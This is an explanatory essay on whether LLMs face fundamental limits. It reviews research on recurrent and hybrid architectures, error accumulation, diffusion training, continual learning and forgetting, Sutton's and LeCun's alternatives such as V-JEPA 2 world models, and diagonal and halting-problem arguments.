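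Very small design choices can determine whether a network has a particular limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Suppose its memory holds two numbers, a and b. In its original form, the layer can mix them at most by replacing both with their average, after which they can't be told apart. Doubling one term in the update lets the layer swap them, turning (a, b) into (b, a). The researchers combined this layer with the transformer's attention layers, which look back over the whole text. With the doubled term, the hybrid network tracked five variables through 128 updates almost perfectly. Without it, accuracy was 36 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Three recent models, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use the layer without the doubling.

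Unlike transformers, recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory, so they can't hold an arbitrarily long list. When the task was to recall one bit from a list of 128, a network made only of Gated DeltaNet layers was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The transformer and the hybrid made almost no mistakes. Only the hybrid could both track a variable through many swaps and then use its value to look up a bit in a list.

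In the paper that proved the TC⁰ limit, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. The shared-cause test applies directly here, because the limits come from parallel computation, which developers need to train on trillions of tokens. The later results show that a network can be more powerful than a transformer and still be nearly as parallel, but such a network is unlikely to solve every practical problem in one quick pass. Designs that can train on a similar scale will probably still have to take extra steps on hard problems, as LLMs do with a chain of thought.

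### LeCun's argument from accumulating error

LeCun's objection is to the way LLMs produce text and not to the number of layers. In talks since 2023, he has argued that each token an LLM writes carries some probability e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer which has gone off course doesn't come back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of making an answer wrong, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7 percent chance of being correct. LeCun concludes that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

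The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, independently of the others, and that no error can be corrected later. In fact, the risk varies widely. An error is very unlikely after "the United States of", but the choice of method at the start of a proof can determine whether the proof succeeds. In 2025 Mikhail Arbuzov and colleagues argued that errors are concentrated in the 5 to 10 percent of tokens where the model makes a real decision. If only 25 of the 500 tokens carry the 1 percent risk and the rest carry none, the answer is correct 78 percent of the time.

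Models also correct themselves. If a model repairs 95 percent of its errors as it makes them, e falls to 0.0005 and the answer of 500 tokens is again right about 78 percent of the time. Accuracy still falls with length, though, to 8 percent at 5,000 tokens. But a model that writes out its reasoning can also find a mistake long after making it. If a model on the right track has a 1 percent chance of leaving it at each step, and a model off the track has a 20 percent chance of getting back, then in the long run the model is on the right track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or 95 percent, of the time. That figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer, so the exponential decline comes from assuming that mistakes are permanent.

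If a model's mistakes are not independent, it can do worse than the independence assumption predicts. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that LLMs made more mistakes on a long, simple task when the earlier text already contained mistakes, and that this was also true of larger models. Models that reason before each answer largely avoided the problem.

Reasoning models don't fit LeCun's formula, which predicts that longer chains of thought would make them worse. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its large base model, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands while the model's score on AIME 2024 rose steeply. LeCun's argument is much stronger for an agent that takes actions it can't undo, such as sending emails or deleting files.

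Replacing the network would do little to stop errors from accumulating. A robot that moves without looking again, or a planner that predicts each future state from its last prediction, also accumulates errors. These systems need a way to notice a mistake and go back, and an LLM can have that too.

### Holding everything else fixed

Most claims that one architecture beats another rest on comparisons between models that also differ in size, data and training, so it is hard to tell whether the architecture caused the improvement. A fair test changes only the network, so any gap that remains is due to the network. If a change in training closes the gap, the older network was not the obstacle.

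Merrill, Li and colleagues came close to this with Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two models with about 7 billion weights each. Olmo 3 is a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that have the doubled term. The hybrid reached the transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. After a further stage of training, it led in every main category of the tests but remained slightly behind on two of the four that the developers had held back.

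On a test of finding information in very long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. But the researchers had used different methods to prepare the two models for long texts. When prepared the same way as the transformer, the hybrid scored 76.9, so less than half of the difference clearly comes from the architecture.

They also trained smaller models of each type, with up to about a billion weights, on identical data. For each architecture they fitted the equation

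L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average penalty for predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β, which determine how quickly more resources pay off, did not differ measurably between the architectures. With both exponents set to 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a difference too large to put down to chance. Because the exponent is so small, a 12 percent lower B means that the hybrid needs over 40 percent fewer tokens to make the last term equally small.

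That would be a valuable saving, but the hybrid improves at about the same rate as the transformer, from a better starting point. The curves don't suggest that the transformer would stop improving at a level the hybrid could pass. The researchers think the hybrid learns faster because it can represent more kinds of computation. They offer a theoretical argument for this but leave testing it to future work.

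### Diffusion models when text is scarce

To train a diffusion language model, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and the network has to restore them. To write, the network starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. It can also hide some of its choices again and revise them.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared next-token prediction with diffusion, using nearly the same transformer for both. The researchers trained 200 models, half of each type, on small collections of text that the models saw many times. With 100 million tokens, next-token prediction was far ahead after a single pass through the data, with a penalty of 7.07 on new text compared with 10.65 for diffusion. The next-token models were at their best after 50 passes,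 then began to memorise their training text. The diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and ended up ahead, with a penalty of 3.55 compared with 3.71 for the best next-token model.

Diffusion therefore makes better use of scarce text but needs much more computing. The computing it needs to overtake next-token prediction grows as the amount of text to the power 2.17, so twice the text takes about 4.5 times the computing. Since human writing is limited and computing is still growing, this trade-off could matter a great deal.

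To find the cause of the gap between next-token and diffusion models, Prabhudesai and colleagues changed how they trained the next-token models. Hiding some of the input tokens did not help, but training on each passage in 16 different word orders nearly closed the gap. They concluded that diffusion models benefit from learning to predict text in many orders.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 600 million weights on 3 billion tokens, making up to 120 passes over the data, and averaged their scores on six tests.

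| Training method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.8 |
| Next-token prediction with randomly hidden input | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Next-token prediction with stronger weight decay | 50.0 |
| Next-token prediction with dropout | 51.3 |

In this experiment, hiding part of the input was enough to match diffusion. The two teams hid tokens in different ways and used different amounts of data, which may be why their results disagree. But weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did better than either hiding input or diffusion, and both techniques are decades old. The next-token models in the first study had only a mild form of weight decay, so that comparison may have been less fair than it looked. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, at least, the poor use of repeated text came mostly from the training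 recipe, and improving it did not require replacing the transformer or next-token prediction.

### Small networks that run in loops

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights and learns from no text. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved about 40 percent of the public puzzles, more than several LLMs thousands of times its size. The researchers credited its design, in which a slow network and a fast one work together in a way loosely inspired by the brain.

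The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, checked this in August 2025. HRM solved 32 percent of a set of puzzles that the foundation keeps private. The foundation then replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. The system's outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in so that the model can improve it, mattered more. The first round of this refinement raised the score by 13 points.

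Much of the remaining success came from the training data. HRM trains on many rotated and recoloured versions of the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, but not on the answers. When the foundation's staff left out all the other training puzzles, the score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 percent. So HRM was mostly learning each puzzle separately, and it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose examples it hadn't trained on.

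Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design further that October. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, and she reported 45 percent on the same puzzles. Removing the supposedly brain-like hierarchy improved the score. She kept the repetition, which lets a very shallow network take many steps in sequence. An LLM gets much the same benefit from writing a chain of thought, and a looped transformer gets it without writing out the steps.

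## Learning after training and learning from the physical world

Critics of LLMs often call two other limits fundamental, and a new network would not remove either. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that an LLM stops learning when its training ends. LeCun objects that LLMs learn from text, while most of what people and animals know comes from watching the physical world and acting in it. Both say machines have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data or practice than a person to reach the same skill.

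### What an LLM keeps from its work

An LLM may be able to write good code in a company's private programming language, even if the language appears nowhere in its training data, when an employee pastes the manual into the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. As the transformer processes the manual, its attention layers compute and store numbers for every token, and the model uses them when it writes. The weights don't change, and the software discards the stored numbers when the conversation ends, so the employee has to provide the manual again in the next conversation.

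The employee can also have the model write notes, which a program adds to later prompts. The notes last as long as someone keeps the files, but the model has to find the right ones and read them again each time. Only retraining changes the model's weights, which lets it write the language without a manual.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness but can't form new lasting memories. The comparison fits a model that has no notes to consult and isn't retrained. But some companies retrain their models often. In 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor said they updated the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, using records of which suggestions programmers had accepted.

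Developers of general chatbots have good reasons to be more careful. They test a model before release, and the results are weak evidence of how the model will behave if it changes afterwards. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages within a day, and Microsoft shut it down.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

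Retraining can also damage what a model already knows. A network with only two weights is enough to show why. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1, and the network has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. The second number of the new input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the error and training changes only w₁. Raising w₁ to 3 solves the new task, but the old input now gives 4 instead of 2. The weights 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Training on the new example alone doesn't reach them because it never penalises mistakes on the old one.

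Training a neural network on new tasks can make it lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about since the 1980s. The simplest remedy is to mix old examples in with the new, which works but makes every update take more computation. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that a model forgets less when it learns a new task by RL than when it learns by imitating examples, because RL changes its existing behaviour less.

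A network can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of picture. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few of the least-used units at regular intervals prevented most of the decline. These were ordinary image networks, so a successor to the LLM that learns by the same error-correcting method could have the same problem.

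### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton is best known for a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use a lot of computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of LLMs often cite it, but Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs are a dead end. In his view, they have no goal beyond predicting text, and they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, so they get no correction from what actually happens. He pointed out that animals learn without a teacher showing them the right action, and said that a system that learned continually from its own actions would not need a separate training phase.

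The method that he and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, temporal-difference learning, shows how such a system can learn without waiting for a final result. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. After one step it has received a reward r and is in a new situation s′, and it makes the correction

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the correction. (The full formula also discounts later rewards.) A commuter who counts minutes in place of rewards might leave home expecting a 30-minute drive. Ten minutes later she meets a traffic jam and expects another 35. With α = 0.2, her estimate for the whole trip rises to 30 + 0.2 × (10 + 35 − 30) = 33 minutes, before she has arrived anywhere. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts, scientists later realised that the brain's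 dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, extended the argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect human data to run short in fields such as mathematics and science, and they want agents to generate their own data. These agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and would use sensors and instruments as well as text. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a heart rate or an exam score, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. They might find ways of reasoning that no human uses. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained to imitate human thought a few centuries ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that only contact with the world could have revealed the error.

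Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This supports their claim about experience but not Sutton's view that LLMs are a dead end, since AlphaProof started from a language model. Patel similarly objected that an LLM could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that text prediction provides no standard of truth and so no real knowledge to build on. But in 2026, systems trained first on text and then on checked answers proved new theorems, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's reply.

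The essay's everyday examples also have the problem that slows down RL outside games. A health agent that tries to improve one person's sleep gets 365 results a year, all affected by weather, work and illness. It would have to pool results from many people or learn much more from each night. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on learning from experience.

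### A design that learns at several speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, try to make the network itself retain what it learns after training. A transformer has two kinds of memory. Its attention layers respond immediately to each new token but keep nothing after the conversation, while its feed-forward layers hold much of what it learned in training but don't change during use. *Nested Learning* adds memories that change during use, but more slowly than attention does.

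The design replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that have different update schedules. One block might update every 512 tokens and the next every 2,048. While the model reads, it computes how each block's weights should change to reduce its errors. When a block's turn comes, it applies the sum of those changes:

θ ← θ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_C)

Here θ is the block's weights, C is the number of tokens between its updates, g is the change computed for each token, and η is the step size. If later text overwrites what a fast block learned, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, the fast blocks take their starting values from what the slower levels have learned, so they can recover lost knowledge. The full system, called Hope, also has a component that learns how to update itself, including how large its own corrections should be.

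To test whether this reduces forgetting, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. One test used Manchu and Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The models studied one language after the other and then translated from both into English. An ordinary model with the study material in its context did far worse this way than when it studied each language separately. Hope with three extra levels of memory studied the languages in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from studying them separately. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation at learning new categories of customer enquiries without losing the old ones.

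The largest version of Hope that the researchers trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer. But when a model had to find the right entry among many similar ones in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope scored 14.8 and the transformer 61.4. A variant of Hope that kept the attention layers scored 60.8. The tests of learning after training covered only two languages and a few hundred categories, far less than a person learns over years in a job, and nobody has shown that the design works at the size of the leading models.

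### Whether notes and a long context are enough

Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that LLMs need to learn in this way. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that broad training and learning within a long context might be enough for most of what people want from AI, and that making contexts longer is an engineering problem. A context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, about 50 hours of reading for a person. A new employee who had read that much about the company would be quite useful.

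Some evidence supports his view. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with different software, probably because that software managed its memory better. The best models also finish about half of tasks that take a person a working week. Neither result required changing the weights.

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that LLMs lack explicit memory, which lets people store a fact or an event after one exposure. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, keeps similar events apart by recording each in a small set of neurons. Training an LLM is more like building implicit memory, such as learning to ride a bicycle through repetition, because it adjusts many weights slightly over many examples. Park thinks that long-term planning and reflection need explicit memory.

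A searchable file of notes already supplies part of an LLM's learning after training, since it records an event after one exposure. Notes are a poorer substitute for practised skill. A medical student with perfect surgical notes still isn't a surgeon, because much of what a surgeon learns is hard to write down and there is no time to consult notes during an operation. An LLM reads far faster than a student, so it may get further with notes. How much further depends on the job, and week-long tests can't measure this for jobs that take years to learn.

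### How much practice a driver needs

LeCun often illustrates sample efficiency with driving. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials. According to the Transformer article, its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving taxis have driven over 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. Fifty hours at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage alone is more than 130,000 times as much.

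Waymo's system learns from driving and isn't an LLM trained on text, but it also needs a lot of data. That need therefore can't come only from learning from text or predicting the next word.

The comparison overstates the teenager's advantage, however. Before the first lesson, the teenager has spent seventeen years seeing, moving and riding in cars, and LeCun himself says that teenagers learn to drive quickly because they already know how the world works. New drivers are also much more dangerous than experienced ones, and Waymo aims to be safer than both. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a company has to drive an enormous distance just to find out whether it has succeeded. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles estimated that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers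 would have had on the same kinds of roads. Waymo employees ran the study, but if the estimate is roughly right, a machine that learns very inefficiently can still end up better than people. AlphaGo Zero also surpassed human players, after far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

Poor sample efficiency is therefore a disadvantage, though it could be a crippling one in medicine or diplomacy, where trials are slow and mistakes can be terrible.

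### LeCun's case against learning from text

In Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In earlier talks, he calculated that a four-year-old has received at least as much data through the eyes alone as a large LLM receives in training. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which adds up to roughly 115 trillion bytes. A large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of around 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes.

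Bytes are a crude measure of what there is to learn, since the optic nerve carries as many in a minute of staring at a wall as in a minute at a busy market. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a learner can only discover regularities where things are partly predictable. But children born blind miss nearly all of those 115 trillion bytes and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. They do touch things, move around and hear the results of what they do, so their case is stronger evidence against the argument from byte counts than against the idea that contact with the world matters.

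The examples in LeCun's slides for a Harvard talk (2024) are harder to dismiss. A ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes, and any house cat can plan complicated movements, but robots could do neither reliably. LeCun concludes that AI is missing "something really big", though he accepts that LLMs are useful. *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (The News International, March 2026) quotes him as saying that they are becoming really good at writing code.

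LeCun proposed his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Wang's review of the same title lists the questions the paper raises, including how a machine can learn "largely by observation", since experiments in the real world are expensive and dangerous. LeCun's answer is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change. An agent would use it to predict the results of several actions, judge how well each result serves its built-in objectives and choose the best. It would plan at several levels of detail. For example, someone in New York who wants to be in Paris decides first to go to the airport, then to take a taxi there, then to stand up from the chair to find one, without planning every muscle movement of the trip in advance.

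LeCun and Sutton would both replace LLMs, but with different things. Sutton wants machines to learn mainly by trial and error. LeCun thinks this wastes too much experience, so he wants them to learn mostly by watching and to use reinforcement learning as little as possible.

### How JEPA learns and plans

LeCun proposes building a world model with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Predicting every pixel of a video is difficult because much of what happens next is unpredictable. If a ball might roll left or right, the single picture with the smallest average error is a blur of both. Video generators can avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random, but they still use most of their computation on details that don't matter for planning, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. At a conference in September 2026, LeCun called predicting pixels a false problem,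 according to the Chinese site Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest test of the idea, which LeCun worked on at Meta. The program cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the numbers for the hidden patches. A copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the right answers. Training reduces the sum of the absolute differences,

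|P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)|

where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the whole clip, Δ marks the hidden places, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the encoder's copy. The networks never have to redraw the picture, so they are free to leave out details that they can't predict.

With that freedom, the encoder could give every clip the same numbers. The prediction would then always be perfect, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, Meta set the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's recent weights instead of training the copy directly.

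At this stage, the system can predict what a video will show but not the effect of an action. The researchers next froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-weight predictor on video of a robot arm. For each frame, this predictor receives the encoded picture, along with the arm's position and next movement, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.

The robot plans from a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the photograph and the current camera picture, samples 800 possible movements and uses the predictor to estimate the result of each. It compares the estimated results with the encoded photograph, keeps the best movements and samples new ones close to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, of at most about 13 centimetres. The camera then takes another picture, and the process starts again.

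### What V-JEPA 2 could do

Meta trained the encoder, which has about a billion weights, on over a million hours of internet video and a million photographs. The robot stage used under 62 hours of video from an existing collection, including failed attempts, without labels for the task or rewards for success. The researchers then tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate people operating robots by remote control. Each pair of figures compares success rates over 20 attempts.

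| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. It needed four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and succeeded 80 percent of the time with the cup and 50 percent with the box. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a planner doesn't need to generate pictures. The win over Octo is weaker evidence because Octo is a small model, with about 93 million weights.

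The researchers did much of the planning themselves. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place, and the program moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate, as LeCun says they do in LLMs, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

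V-JEPA 2 doesn't learn like a child either, since it trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It differs from an LLM in its data and training objective, but its encoder and predictor are both transformers. Their weights stay fixed while the robot works, so V-JEPA 2 doesn't address Sutton's complaint.

### Newer world models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, although LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that it had no product or research results.

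Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem that LeCun and academic colleagues have since published about LeJEPA, a newer version of JEPA. LeJEPA requires the encodings to follow a bell-shaped distribution, which prevents the encoder from giving every input the same numbers. According to the theorem, the encoding must match the real variables behind the pictures, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. This holds only if those variables also follow a bell-shaped distribution and the training data explores the possible situations evenly.

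The second condition could be a serious obstacle. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, LeJEPA recovered the joint angles accurately (R² about 0.95) when the training pictures covered all positions evenly. When the pictures came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5, because such an arm keeps returning to the same few positions. A robot that learns on the job would mostly collect this uneven kind of data. Current world models also proved brittle in a companion paper's tests.

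NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes another project that addresses the problem of fixed weights. Its world model responds to surprises while planning, such as an object that weighs less than expected. LeCun is one of the researchers. If the method works widely, it would combine learning after training with learning from the physical world, the two changes that he and Sutton call for.

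Other researchers' models do generate pictures. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Dreamer 4, which learned to predict the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised by RL inside its own predictions. Finding diamonds in Minecraft takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 2025 Dreamer 4 became the first system to do it without practising in the real game, though it succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Practising inside a model's predictions is one way to get more out of scarce experience, and Dreamer 4 uses a transformer to do it.

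### Whether LLMs already learn about the physical world

Most leading LLMs now train on images as well as text, and some also train on sound and video. In 2023 Google DeepMind turned the movements of a robot arm into tokens and trained a language model to produce them. The result, RT-2, succeeded in 62 percent of tests with unfamiliar objects and settings, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model trained only on robot data. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence built a robot controller, π0.5, on a small language model that could also process images. In the company's tests, robots using it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, putting dishes in the sink and wiping up spills. The robots were slow and made mistakes, but LeCun's example of clearing the table now distinguishes his approach less clearly from one that starts with a language model.

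Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that an LLM is already a restricted kind of world model. He defines a world model as a set of possible states, a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state. For an LLM, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the new state is the longer text.

This definition proves less than it seems to, because its rule for how the state changes is simply that the text gets one token longer, which is also true of text on a typewriter. As Dubois acknowledges, everything the LLM has learned goes into choosing the token. His better evidence comes from studies of networks' internal activity. Researchers could read the state of an Othello board from the activity of a network trained only on lists of moves, with over 99 percent accuracy, and they found a rough map of the world inside Llama 2. Such a network can represent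 more than its output shows, although the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested were poor at applying what they had learned to new tasks.

Dubois also describes several training methods that lie between LLMs and JEPA. A model can learn to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state. These methods can all use ordinary text, but the last step toward JEPA, predicting the effects of actions, requires records of those actions. Dubois estimates that about a billion such examples exist, compared with 10 trillion tokens of text. V-JEPA 2 suggests that this shortage may matter less than he thinks, since the model learned mostly from video without records of actions and needed less than 62 hours of video with them. Dubois agrees with LeCun's main point that current LLMs can't plan by predicting the effects of actions in the world, but he expects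 researchers to achieve this by gradually changing existing systems.

People in this debate often use "world model" to mean different things. For LeCun, a world model predicts abstract states; for Google DeepMind, it may generate video that a user can walk around in; and for Dubois, an ordinary chatbot qualifies. Alexandre LeBrun, the head of AMI Labs, joked in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". The claim that AI needs a world model is hard to test until someone specifies what the model must predict and how accurately.

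### What the rivals have shown so far

The rival designs have produced results on narrow problems. V-JEPA 2 can move cups and boxes after training on very little robot data, Dreamer 4 learned to play one game from recordings, and Hope can retain two newly learned languages at once. None of them handles nearly as wide a range of tasks as LLMs do. No JEPA system or agent trained purely by experience can write software, explain a contract and prove a theorem. Their developers didn't build them for that and spent far less on them, so the gap doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. But nobody has yet shown that these designs would work at the scale of an LLM and across the same range of tasks.

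The people who emphasise these limits most generally expect machines to overcome them. LeCun has no doubt that AI will surpass people in every domain, and he writes in his Harvard slides that we should welcome it. Sutton told Patel he thinks digital minds, or people enhanced by technology, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says the field has returned to an "age of research", and he hopes to build a system that could learn any job the way a gifted teenager does. Their favourite comparison, with children and cats, is also evidence against a general limit on AI. It shows that some physical systems learn quickly from little data, so the difficulty can't lie in learning itself.

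## Limits that bind every machine, and where humans stand

The designs that LeCun and Sutton propose would still run as computer programs, and some mathematical results apply to every computer program. If one of those results prevented machines from exceeding human level, step 2 of the argument would be true, because no change of network, data or training could get around it. Such a result would have to restrict machines more tightly than it restricts people, so it matters whether it also applies to the human brain.

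### Why every model gets something wrong

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that every possible LLM must give a false answer to some question. It uses a diagonal argument, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose a program can list all the models of some kind, one after another, and every question has a yes-or-no answer. A table can then show how each model answers each question.

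| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2 and model 3's answer to question 3, so each model is wrong at least once. The list can go on forever and include every model at every stage of its training, so neither more training nor a different architecture helps. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't help either, because the pair is another entry on the list.

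The proof works by defining the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. Those answers have no connection to chemistry, law or any other subject. A program can get them all right by running each model on its own question and reversing the result, but that program can't be on the list of models.

The proof also guarantees only one error per model and doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions people ask. Mohsin and colleagues add that a similar construction gives every model infinitely many errors, and they conclude that false answers are "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because a model that errs only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors but only seven in the first million questions.

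The same trick works on people. We could number everyone alive and declare that person 1 is wrong about question 1, person 2 about question 2, and so on. Everyone would then be wrong about something, but that doesn't rule out human-level intelligence.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Alan Turing's halting problem, from 1936, is to predict whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that a program H always predicted this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

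Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that answers every question of this kind must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only 50, an engineer could add a list of 50 corrections, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

This assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model that sometimes answers "I don't know" can avoid the mistakes and still be very useful. In 2006 researchers at Microsoft described Terminator, a tool that tries to prove that pieces of code in device drivers will finish running. It finds a proof for many of them and stops without an answer on others.

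People have no general method for determining whether a program will stop either. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of a few lines can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. For more than 250 years, mathematicians have been unable to prove the conjecture or find an exception, so they don't know whether the program would ever stop.

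Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a finite model can't store unlimited facts. A million unrelated yes-or-no facts take a million bits, because no pattern allows a shorter description. Brains are finite too, and both people and models can look things up.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statement unproved if it can express basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself. His method produces a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood about arithmetic. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

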